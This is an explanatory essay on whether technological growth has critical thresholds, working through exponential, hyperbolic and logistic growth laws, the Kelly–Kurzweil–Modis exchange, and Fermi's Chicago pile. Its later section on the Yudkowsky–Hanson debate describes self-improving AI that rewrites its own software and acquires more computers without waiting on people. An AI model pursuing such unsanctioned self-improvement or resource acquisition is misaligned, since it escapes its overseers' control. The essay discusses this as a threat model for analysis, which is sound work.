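# Whether technological growth has critical thresholds or looks the same at every scale

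## The dispute and the curves it concerns

Technological growth is the increase in what tools, machines and methods can do. Its measures include the price of a calculation, the number of patents and output per hour of work. Some of these have grown exponentially for decades, rising by a roughly constant percentage each year. Writers on technology disagree about whether such a curve has critical thresholds. Some hold that an exponential looks the same at every scale, so no date or level of capability is special. Others hold that a process can start to behave differently once it passes a certain size or capability, even if the quantity driving it rises smoothly.

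Much of the argument concerns the "singularity", futurists' name for a time when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too rapid or too strange to foresee. Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer, argued against the idea in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium. The last stretch of an exponential curve looks almost vertical on ordinary axes. If the plot is extended by a decade, that stretch looks flat and the new last stretch looks almost vertical. An observer at any date would therefore think the singularity was imminent, and Kelly concluded that it is "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument about artificial intelligence in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, writing that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is "one smooth curve".

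Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposing view in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "Probably" to the question that titles one entry, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They grant that AI progress can look incremental, and they cite measurements by the research organisation METR that show a roughly exponential rise in the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. But they deny that a smooth rise in one quantity guarantees tame results. A little more uranium turns a nuclear reaction that dies out into one that runs away, and the brains of human ancestors grew by small steps until their owners could do things no other animal could. They say nobody knows where the corresponding thresholds lie for AI. They don't find an unbroken exponential comforting either, since bacteria that double every hour take a day or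 two to become visible in a dish and then a few hours to cover it.

The dispute affects how far trends can be used for forecasting. Yudkowsky (2007) divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, one of which, "Accelerating Change", makes the strong claim that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves and is to that extent predictable. If so, past trends can be extended to forecast the next decade, but if there are thresholds, such forecasts will fail at some point, perhaps without warning. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should act before anything looks alarming, since hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to cover the rest. They add that their case against building superintelligence would stand even if AI crossed no threshold and improved slowly. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*,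 reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on a level of capability past which AI improves itself almost at once, though he doubts that this is the right focus.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Kelly was criticizing the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book put the singularity around 2045. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He maintained only that smooth growth becomes explosive in its effects once it reaches "transformative levels". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, still attributes an unmistakable break to Kurzweil and contrasts it with Altman's gradual transition. The labels are a poor guide to these positions, and the curves are easier to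 define.

### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic plots

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time, such as 3% a year. Growth is exponential when this rate stays constant, so that the increase is always proportional to the current amount. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% of its current balance every year.

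The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. Under exponential growth, and only there, every doubling takes equally long: divide the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, by the growth rate. At 3% a year, compounding continuously, the answer is 23.1 years. (A bank that credited interest once a year would need 23.4.)

The bank account grows through positive feedback, a loop in which growth adds to the cause of further growth. Interest enlarges the balance, and a larger balance earns more interest. Breeding animals are another example, and Altman imagines a third, in which people build the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means and those robots then run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots. Positive feedback does not necessarily raise the growth rate. If twice as many robots build exactly twice as many new ones in a year, the growth rate stays the same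 and the result is a plain exponential.

"Acceleration" can mean a rise in the absolute amount gained each year or a rise in the percentage growth rate. At 3% interest, a balance of £100 gains £3 in a year and a balance of £200 gains £6, so the yearly gain doubles while the growth rate stays the same. Many claims that technology is accelerating are true in the first sense but unproven in the second, and only growth that accelerates in the second sense is faster than exponential.

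A logarithmic plot makes the difference visible. Its vertical axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The line bends up if the growth rate rises and down if it falls. Kurzweil illustrates this with the early internet. The Arpanet, its forerunner, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, the first of which took a year. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, also in three doublings. The two episodes look identical on a logarithmic plot, though the earlier one would be too small to see on ordinary axes. The logarithmic plot doesn't show that only a few thousand scientists cared about the earlier episode at the time, while the later one changed a good deal of ordinary life.

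Kurzweil sets two conditions for extending a straight line on such a plot. First, the time axis must be linear. Kelly had reproduced a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, which someone had extended to the present so that the singularity seemed imminent, and Kurzweil replied that nobody may extend a chart of that type. Second, the technologies that carry the trend must still have room to improve. This is a large concession for a defender of smooth curves, because a straight line through past data cannot show that such room remains.

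### One growth law and its three cases

A single equation covers exponential growth along with slower and faster kinds:

dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is its increase per unit of time, c is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that economists commonly use this form and that researchers modelling self-improving AI have recently adopted it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains that the pattern of growth depends on whether p is below, at or above 1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^(p−1). As A increases, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

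With p = 1 the growth rate is the constant c, and growth is exponential. With p below 1 the growth rate falls as A increases, although A never stops rising. At p = 0 the curve is a straight line, and at p = 0.5 it is a quadratic, which keeps steepening but eventually falls behind any exponential. With p above 1 the growth rate rises as A increases, so growth is hyperbolic and overtakes every exponential.

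The table shows three curves, with time in years. In each, A starts at 1 and initially grows by 3% a year, so c = 0.03 whatever the exponent.

| Growth exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 27.6 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 1.32 | 2.10 |
| p = 1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 1.35 | 2.46 |
| p = 2 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 1.43 | 10.0 |

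Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. With p = 0.5 that factor is about 1.41, so the doublings take longer and longer. With p = 2 it is one half, so infinitely many doublings, taking 16.7 years, 8.3, 4.2 and so on, fit into 33.3 years. The exact solution, A = 1/(1 − 0.03t), gives the same limit, since its denominator reaches zero when t is 33.3.

Such a date, when a model's quantity becomes infinite, is called a finite-time singularity. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) gives the general formula for it. In the notation used here, the date is 1/((p − 1)cA₀^(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting size. The date gets later as p gets closer to 1. With p = 1.1 and the same start, it is 333 years away.

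One can use a hyperbolic model without believing that growth will reach infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes it will. He compares them with models in physics, where a singularity is a sign that the model must break down before that point, when something it leaves out takes over. A hyperbola can still be the best description of growth until then. That period may last only a few years but include enormous growth, as the last few doublings in the example suggest. Ord also warns against treating all super-exponential growth as hyperbolic. Under the law dA/dt = A log A, with A starting above 1, the growth rate rises without limit, but A stays finite at every date. Within the power law, though, any p above 1 produces a singularity.

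The columns of sizes show how a short record can fit a slowdown and an explosion equally well. After ten years the three curves are within about 8% of one another, and estimates in economic history are often less accurate than that. After thirty years one curve is four times as high as the next.

### Curves with a ceiling

Bacteria growing in a dish eventually run out of space. The standard equation for growth that meets a limit is the logistic, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where k is the growth rate when A is very small and K is the ceiling. Its solution, the logistic curve or S-curve, starts almost exponentially, grows fastest in absolute terms at half the ceiling and then levels off. Suppose k is 3% a year, K is 1,000 and A starts at 1. After a century, the logistic curve is at 19.7 and the pure exponential is at 20.1, a difference few measurements would detect. After 230 years, the exponential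 has reached about 1,000 and the logistic about 500.

Hyperbolic growth can meet a ceiling in the same way. Ord thinks this could easily happen to self-improving AI, with a hyperbola fitting well until the quantity nears its upper bound. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* models a limit that rises with the population, as it might if more people found more ways of feeding people. It uses the logistic equation, which Malthus's successors devised to limit exponential growth, in the form dA/dt = cA(K − A), where A is the population and K is its limit. If K increases as A^δ with δ above 1, K grows faster than A, so subtracting A eventually makes little difference. The equation then approaches dA/dt = cA^(1+δ), which gives hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity.

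The logistic with a fixed ceiling has a special size, K, and a population at nine tenths of K behaves quite differently from one at a hundredth of it. The power law has no such size, whether p is 1 or 2. In the worked example, the growth rate is 3% when A is 1, 6% when A is 2 and 12% when A is 4, rising by the same rule throughout. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) plots growth rates directly. The exponential's rate is flat, while the hyperbola's rises steadily, with no burst of unusual acceleration that could count as a take-off. The bend visible on an ordinary plot comes from the choice of axes.

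Acceleration and a threshold are therefore different claims, and evidence for one is not enough to establish the other. If growth rates have risen over ten thousand years, they may have followed a single law with p above 1 the whole time. Showing a threshold would require evidence that c or p changed once A passed some value, or that something the growth law leaves out, such as a ceiling or a competitor, began to affect A.

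## Self-similar growth and the argument that no point is special

A curve is self-similar if it stays the same under some change of scale, such as relabelling the vertical axis or sliding the whole plot along in time. Exponential, hyperbolic and slower growth all have a symmetry of this sort, but the symmetries differ, and each leaves something that could still count as special.

### What each curve leaves unchanged

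An exponential with growth rate g obeys

A(t + s) = e^(gs) A(t)

Under exponential growth, waiting s years multiplies the quantity by a fixed number. At 3% a year, the curve that begins 23.1 years from now is today's curve with every value doubled. No date or size stands out, but the doubling time does, because every doubling takes 23.1 years and stretching the time axis would produce a different exponential.

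With p = 2, the formula for a hyperbola is

A = C/(T − t)

where T is the date of the singularity and C is a constant. Halving the time left doubles A, whether the time left falls from a thousand years to five hundred or from two days to one. So no duration is special, but the date T is, and an observer can work out how far off it lies. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), which means that growth of 3% a year leaves 33.3 years to go and growth of 6% leaves 16.7. Now suppose somebody on an exponential makes the same calculation. Growth of 3% gives 33.3 years to go. Next year it gives 33.3 years again, and a century later it still does. This is an exact version of Kelly's mirage: the deadline belongs to a hyperbola, and the observer isn't on one.

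When p is below 1, the special date lies in the past. A is then proportional to (t − t₀)^(1/(1−p)), where t₀ is the date at which growth began from nothing. At p = 0.5, doubling the time since t₀ quadruples A. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports an argument from economics that knowledge should neither become infinite at a finite date nor have been zero at a finite date in the past. Only p = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg, like Ord, doesn't think a singularity disqualifies a model, but the result does show that the symmetry of the exponential requires p to be exactly 1. In the worked example with an initial growth rate of 3%, changing p from 1 to 1.01 puts a singularity 3,333 years in the future, and changing it to 0.99 puts the beginning of growth 3,333 years in the past.

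None of these laws singles out a size. If A starts k times as large, it follows the same course k times as high and k^(p−1) times as fast. Logistic growth does single out a size because it has a ceiling, and a half-turn about the midpoint is the only operation that leaves its curve unchanged.

| Curve | Operation that gives it back | Special date | Special size | Characteristic duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
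| Exponential, p = 1 | Shift in time, with size rescaled | None | None | Doubling time |
| Hyperbola, p above 1 | Stretch of the time left, with size rescaled | The singularity | None | None |
| Power of elapsed time, p below 1 | Stretch of the time since the start, with size rescaled | The start | None | None |
| Logistic | Half-turn about the midpoint | The midpoint | The ceiling and half of it | Early doubling time |

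### Kelly's argument and the moving knee

Kelly's reasoning in The Technium comes down to four steps:

1. Technology, and evolution before it, has grown exponentially for as far back as the charts reach, which Kelly takes to be the beginning of the cosmos.
2. The singularity is the point at which the plotted curve turns nearly vertical.
3. On an exponential, that point lies at the end of whatever stretch someone chooses to plot.
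4. Observers at every date therefore find the singularity near, and the word picks out no event.

The claim about plots is true, and Kelly illustrates it with a series of drawings by Philip Winston, the last of which has a logarithmic axis and no bend.

On ordinary axes, the place where an exponential curve seems to bend upwards, its "knee", depends on the range plotted. If the knee is defined as the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the height of the plot, then at 3% growth a year it always lies 76.8 years before the right-hand edge. A plot of years 0 to 200 has its knee at year 123, and a plot of years 0 to 300 has it at year 223. On the longer plot, the curve at year 123 reaches only 0.5% of the height, too low to distinguish from the baseline. Doubling the top value of the vertical axis while keeping the same years also moves the knee later by one doubling time. *Why the Singularity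 Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) makes the same point against Kurzweil, who had described Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one of many trends approaching their knee. Kelly's argument is decisive against describing trends this way.

Kevin Kenny, commenting on the post at Princeton CITP, suggested that people notice proportional changes and seldom absolute ones. A clerk might take a minute over a ledger entry, an adding machine a couple of seconds and a punched-card tabulator a hundredth of a second, and each step felt enormous. Nobody would notice an extra hundred operations a second on a machine that already does billions. This is a good reason to judge progress by ratios and plot it on a logarithmic scale, but it concerns only how people perceive progress. Equal ratios can have very unequal consequences, as Kurzweil's example of the Arpanet showed.

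### Charts that count back from the present

Kelly also discusses "Countdown to Singularity", a chart from Kurzweil's 2005 book. It plots major events in evolution and technology, with the time before the present on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book was published, so he extended the line to the previous month. The extended line implied that inventions on the scale of agriculture or the computer should be arriving about a week apart.

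Drum expected intelligent machines and thought Kurzweil broadly right, but he objected that this line had plainly failed, since no such inventions were arriving every week. Kelly drew a different lesson from the extended chart, which put the singularity at the present moment. He thought Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument does not depend on who the observer is.) Kelly also claimed that any graph with two logarithmic axes shows a singularity at time zero, "that is, now", and he treated this as a property of exponential growth.

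That general claim is wrong. Full moons come about 29.5 days apart, so on such a chart they would form a level line all the way to the present. An exponential doesn't give a sloping straight line either. Suppose important events become 3% more frequent each year and now come 10 years apart. Ten years ago they came 13.5 years apart, a century ago about 200, and a thousand years ago about 10^14, far longer than the age of the universe. On Kurzweil's axes, the curve climbs very steeply into the past and flattens out at 10 years near the present, with no singularity at time zero or anywhere else.

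The line is straight if the gap between inventions stays a fixed fraction of the time before the present. Drum's figures roughly fit this, with gaps of several thousand years ten thousand years ago, a few decades a century ago, and a week in the past month. The frequency of inventions at time t is then proportional to 1/(T − t), a hyperbola whose special date, T, is the date the chart was drawn.

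Two features of the chart push any set of events towards this shape. First, a completed gap can't be longer than the time since it began, so an event a century ago can't have a completed gap of two centuries after it. All the points therefore lie below a diagonal that runs down to zero at the present. Second, a change of observer barely moves the points on a logarithmic axis. In Modis's list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe, which Kurzweil also used, the gap after each milestone is typically about half the time between it and the present. The wheel and writing come 4,907 years before 2000 and 4,707 years before 1800, a difference of 4% that would be invisible on the chart. Franklin would indeed have drawn almost the same line. Extended to within a year of his own time, it would have implied a milestone in about six months, but the next one on Modis's list falls around 1900.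 Kelly was right that the view repeats itself, but it does so because the axis measures time back from the observer, and the prediction fails each time.

The choice of events may add to the effect. In an afterthought to his chapter, Modis wonders whether there has been any acceleration at all. An acquaintance had told him to add Facebook to the list of milestones, and he doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. If people collectively remember fewer events from the more distant past, that alone could crowd the milestones towards the present. Sandberg warns of the same bias, and adds that people can easily pick events, even unconsciously, to fit a pattern they expect. Neither shows how large the bias is, but until somebody does, charts of milestones are weak evidence for any growth law.

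Calling the growth in Modis's list "exponential" can also mislead, because his fitted curve is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in years. He numbered the milestones in order and fitted an exponential to the amount of change each one brought. Because he assumed that bigger changes come after shorter gaps, each gap in the fit is less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite number of years. The fit put new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within a further year. That forecast has failed. Modis's alternative, a logistic fit to the same data, put the next milestone in 2033.

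### An event horizon instead of infinity

Kurzweil had already answered Drum by email, explaining that he ruled out extending such charts because a logarithmic time axis has no room for the future. He added that neither an exponential nor a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, ever reaches infinity, though both eventually reach fantastic levels. In his 2006 answer to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that the metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from inside which light can't escape, and had never referred to a point of infinity. Density at the horizon is finite, but someone outside has difficulty seeing past it, just as people living before a profound transformation have difficulty seeing what follows. He thinks they can still reason about it.

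This rejects Kelly's second step, which identifies the singularity with the vertical part of a plot, but it doesn't explain why the horizon should stay at one date. If the horizon is just the limit of foresight, it moves with the observer, much as Kelly's mirage does. People in 1900 could not see far into the twentieth century, and people in 2000 could see no further into the twenty-first. Kurzweil therefore needs a fixed threshold, which he takes from the human brain. He estimates that a working simulation of every brain region would take between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and he uses the higher figure to be cautious. Computers pass that level in the same year however anyone draws the axes, and the symmetry of the curve has no bearing on it because the level isn't derived from the curve.

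In a comment printed with Modis's chapter, Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who applied the word "singularity" to technology, similarly asks what level of computing and software is enough to produce superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will get that far. Kelly's argument doesn't help answer either question.

Kurzweil also makes a stronger claim, which is harder to reconcile with his agreement that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He expects the process that creates intelligence to go into "hyper drive" once engineers can model and extend human intelligence. A curve can cross a threshold and stay on the same course, but "hyper drive" suggests that the growth law itself changes. Evidence for that change would have to come from how research works, because a straight line through past prices can't provide it.

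### S-curves, single and in succession

Modis disputes the first step in Kelly's argument, though he is responding to Kurzweil. He argues that natural growth that looks exponential is always the early part of an S-curve. He then tries to estimate how much growth remains when a trend starts to look explosive.

Modis compares a logistic with the exponential it resembles at the start. When the logistic has reached a fraction x of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by the fraction x/(1 − x). The difference is 11% when the logistic is at 10% of its ceiling, 15% when it is at 13%, and 100% at the midpoint. Modis thinks most readers would call a 15% difference significant, so he places the knee no later than 13% of the ceiling. He takes 10% as the earliest possible position because he thinks nothing smaller can seriously affect society, just as a seedling below a tenth of the tree's final height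 is still vulnerable to rabbits. On this reckoning, a trend at its knee will grow to roughly seven to ten times its present size.

One of Modis's historical cases is cumulative American oil production, which followed an exponential closely from 1859 to 1951 and then fell below it. He puts the knee of the curve in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. Cumulative production was then about 7% of his curve's eventual ceiling, which left room for a fourteenfold rise. For Moore's law, he used Gordon Moore's expectation that three more generations of chips remained. Three doublings make a factor of eight at most, so the level when Modis wrote was about 12.5% of the ceiling.

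The estimate depends heavily on Modis's choice of 15%, which he admits is a matter of judgement. Someone who could detect a 5% difference would place the knee at 4.8% of the ceiling, with a 21-fold rise to come, and someone who could detect 1% would place it at about 1%, with a hundredfold rise. The rule also can't be used while a trend is unfolding, because finding the fraction requires knowing the ceiling. The rule about seedlings is weaker still, because a technology affects society through what it can do now, and the size it will eventually reach has no obvious bearing on that. Modis does establish that a good exponential fit over ninety years, as with American oil, is compatible with a ceiling not far above the level reached by then.

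In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says he had made the point about S-curves himself. Each method of computing follows one, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. As one method nears its limit, engineers move to another. They shrank vacuum tubes through the 1950s until that approach reached its limit, then turned to transistors and after that to integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil reports that the measure he cares about, calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, had risen somewhat faster than exponentially for over a century up to 2008, where his chart ended. He accepts that physics sets a final limit, but puts it trillions of times above the level at the time. He also objects that most of Modis's cases, such as deaths in car accidents, are nothing like information technology.

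Kurzweil and Modis agree that growth ends, but Modis expects about a tenfold increase before it does and Kurzweil about a trillionfold. Their measures also differ, since the number of transistors on a chip can level off while the price of a calculation keeps falling. If Kurzweil's limit is right, computing in 2012 stood at around a trillionth of its ceiling, and by Modis's rule it could not yet have had a serious effect on anybody. Since it already had, either the ceiling was much closer than Kurzweil thought or Modis's rule is wrong. The rule is more likely to be wrong, because little evidence supports it.

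A succession of S-curves can continue an exponential, but it can also produce other shapes. Suppose each new technology raises the ceiling tenfold. If a new one arrives every 20 years, the steps follow an exponential averaging 11.5% a year. If they arrive after 20 years, then 10, then 5, and the gaps keep halving, the steps follow a hyperbola and converge on a date 40 years from the start. Sandberg reports that in 1975 Meyer and Vallée found a similar pattern in fields such as power, speed and typesetting, where growth was faster than exponential and made up of smaller logistic curves. If the technologies instead keep arriving every 20 years but raise the ceiling tenfold, then threefold, then by half, and by less each time after that, the overall curve levels off.

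Modis expects that last pattern. He describes a chain of S-curves inside a larger "envelope" S-curve. Successive technologies last longer until the envelope reaches its midpoint, and then their lives shorten. Modis suggests that a worker loading lorries at a computer factory could infer that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted if the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. Kurzweil instead takes ever quicker replacement of one method by the next as a sign of acceleration. Past steps alone can't settle which of them is right, because that depends on how large the coming steps are.

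Even a chain of methods that grows exponentially on average loses part of the symmetry. In the 20-year example, the curve repeats itself only after a shift of exactly 20 years. Some dates between repeats matter a good deal to the people involved, because one method is slowing and the next has not yet taken over.

### What the argument proves and what it assumes

Kelly's argument proves that a pure exponential has no knee. Anyone who claims that a trend is "about to take off" because its plot is steep at the right-hand edge is mistaking an effect of the axis scaling for a change in the trend. Exponential growth alone also doesn't imply an explosion, as a later post at Princeton CITP points out with the example of a bank account that earns 1% interest.

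But the argument assumes that the process is a pure exponential and will stay one, which is almost certainly false over a long enough future. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time. Anything that needs physical resources must eventually grow no faster than that, which means p of about two thirds in the power law. Sandberg is less sure that a similar limit applies to knowledge. The assumption is also doubtful for the past. A pure exponential has a constant growth rate, but Paul Christiano noted in a comment at Princeton CITP that the growth rate of population had risen over history from 0.001% a year to 1%.

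Kurzweil's own law of growth isn't a pure exponential either. In Sandberg's summary, more effective technology attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such a curve does have a special date. If the growth rate rises by 2% of itself each year, that date is when the rate reaches 2%. The quantity has grown only 2.7-fold in all the time before then, and about 1,600-fold in total by a century later. The change is smooth, but rescaling the axes doesn't alter its date.

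John Q (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, gives an economic reason to doubt that steady growth is the default. The argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is how much more computing people buy, in percentage terms, when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, computing takes a rising share of the economy as it gets cheaper, and more and more industries start to improve at the pace of computers. Communications had already done so, jumping from productivity growth of 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990. If the elasticity is below one, computing becomes almost free, its share shrinks, and the rest of the economy keeps growing at its own slower pace. Growth of about 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one. John Q allows that it might stay there if most problems are like weather forecasting, where each equal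 improvement takes a multiple of the computing power, because demand could then grow in step with supply. Without such a mechanism, a constant growth rate is a coincidence that needs explaining.

In his essay in The Technium, Kelly asks whether human minds are the kind that can build a smarter mind, which can then build one smarter still. He notes that a chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant and still can't do it, and he leaves open whether humans have passed that threshold. His fourth and, he says, most important point is that shifts from one level of organisation to another do occur, and change "the rules of the game", but nobody can perceive them from within. At the level of a single neuron, the growth of a brain would look like a slow gathering of more neurons, with no moment at which a mind appeared. He thinks language and writing came about in the same way, and that people recognised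 the change only after they had made it.

In a later exchange on Substack, a reader objected that phase transitions, such as the freezing of water, have nothing to do with rates, and that the rules shift abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had conflated the two ideas, and wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now". His claim that such changes are imperceptible rests on examples that probably took many generations, and he gives no reason why one that took a few years would be as hard to notice. If such changes are imperceptible, though, the lack of a visible break in a trend is poor evidence that no threshold has been crossed.

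## Kinds of threshold

Whether a threshold shows up as a break in a trend depends on its kind. Writers on growth use the word for the point at which a feedback loop sustains itself, the size at which one cause of growth overtakes another, the level a process must exceed to survive, and a level that outside circumstances happen to set. Several of these leave no break in the curve where people look for one.

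### Feedback thresholds and the Chicago pile

A feedback threshold is the point at which each round of a feedback loop produces enough to sustain or enlarge the next. The usual example is nuclear fission. A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other atoms, while the rest escape or are absorbed by other materials. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leaves in the next generation, so the threshold is k = 1. Individual fissions are the same just below the threshold as just above it, but after 1,000 generations, k = 0.99 leaves about 0.00004 of the starting number of neutrons, while k = 1.01 gives about 21,000 times the starting number.

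A larger pile has a higher k because a neutron passes more uranium before it can escape through the surface. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) defines the critical size as the quantity of uranium that a chain reaction needs under given conditions. Purer materials lower the critical size because impurities capture neutrons, and with bad enough materials no pile would be large enough.

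*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first pile to pass k = 1, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. The team held the reaction down with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and on 2 December 1942 they drew the last rod out in stages. At each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut the pile down.

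The pile's k was 1.0006. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a longer 2008 version of the story, which stresses the difference between 1.0006 and 0.9994. After 10,000 generations, a k of 0.9994 leaves 0.25% of the original neutrons, while a k of 1.0006 gives 400 times the original number.

The neutron count levels off when k is below 1 because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and each one starts a chain that eventually dies out. Such a chain contains 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, which is 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. The count therefore settles at a higher level each time k gets closer to 1, and at k = 1 it does not settle.

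Fermi's team could find the threshold for a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before their pile reached it. As Fermi (1952) describes in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the neutron intensity at its centre. If the materials could only just sustain a reaction in a pile of infinite size, this ratio would stay constant as the pile grew. With better materials, it falls and reaches zero at the critical size. The ratio was 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56.

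Anyone who plotted only the intensity would have missed this. The intensity rose from 4,400 at layer 51 to 12,400 at layer 54. Another rise in the same proportion would have brought it to about 35,000 at layer 57, but with the cadmium out, it had no steady value there. Estimates made from the materials alone were not much better. According to the U.S. government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the materials' multiplication factors by about 0.003 or 0.004. This small error was several times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's multiplication factor exceeded 1.

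Crossing the threshold was also slow. About 0.6% of fission neutrons are "delayed", because they come from the later breakdown of fission products. The rest are "prompt" neutrons, which the atom releases as it splits. Yudkowsky gives the Chicago pile a k of 0.9946 for prompt neutrons alone, so the reaction could grow no faster than the delayed neutrons allowed. If k for prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Besides the threshold at k = 1, where decay turns into growth, the pile therefore has a second one at a total k of about 1.006, above which the reaction no longer has to wait for the delayed neutrons and grows very fast.

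Fermi found that the pile responded more and more slowly as it approached the critical point from either side. With a control strip one centimetre from the critical position, the intensity took hours to change appreciably. He reported that even with all the cadmium out, it took about a minute to double, not the two minutes Yudkowsky gives. Operators could hold the intensity steady by hand.

Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* takes its title from Fermi's announcement that the reaction was sustaining itself. As he said, the neutron count grew exponentially once the pile had passed the threshold, so somebody who saw only a later stretch of the recording could not have told when the growth began. The threshold was a value of k and did not depend on the number of neutrons. Kelly's argument about plots therefore applies to the neutron count but not to the threshold.

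Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that a nuclear pile going critical is a different event from the leap in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions. The leap came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, with no energy source of intermediate strength between them. Grace considers whether critical mass might also explain the leap, by ruling out weak nuclear bombs, but fission was discovered less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion, so the absence of weak bombs can't explain much of it. The pile may still be a good model of self-improving AI, but it gives no reason to expect AI to arrive as abruptly as nuclear weapons did.

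### Multiplication factors for discoveries

Yudkowsky uses the pile to ask whether a self-improving AI, or a population of them, could pass a similar threshold. He says he is not arguing by analogy, and sketches three cases.

With k below 1, self-improvement dies out. For example, a system might get an improvement of log w from an amount of work w, add that gain to its work, and try again. If w is 1,000, with natural logarithms, the first result is 6.908 and the second is 6.915, and further rounds don't change the third decimal place. With k slightly above 1, AIs gradually take over economic work, and growth accelerates smoothly. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy's doubling time could fall to between a month and a year. In the third case, the counterpart of prompt k is far above 1. An AI rewrites its own software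 or gets more computers, and each gain quickly leads to the next because the AI doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

The argument for the second case uses k loosely when it takes the roughly exponential growth of the world economy as a sign that k is about 1. A pile with k = 2 also grows exponentially, only much faster. Steady exponential growth suggests that k has stayed constant, but calculating k from the growth rate requires knowing how long a generation takes.

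A deeper difficulty is that discoveries don't repeat the way neutrons do much the same thing each time. Nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in his exchange with Hanson, but argues that if improvements trigger further improvements regularly enough, one can still ask how many each triggers on average. That average may not stay constant, because people tend to make the easy improvements first.

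Hanson describes groups of tools that help to improve one another. He thinks such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy for a long time. His test case is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

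Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's loop was too weak because better software left the brains that designed it unchanged. He and Hanson therefore agree that Engelbart fell short of a feedback threshold, but they disagree about whether an AI that could redesign itself would still depend on everyone else. Economic models of automated research replace the metaphorical k with a more exact quantity, the returns to research, r.

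### Crossover sizes

Growth can also have two causes, one of which matters more as the quantity gets larger. Suppose that inventions lead to new inventions singly and also in pairs, when somebody combines two of them. The first source grows with the number of inventions, N, and the second with the number of pairs, which is roughly proportional to N². The growth law is then

dN/dt = aN + bN²

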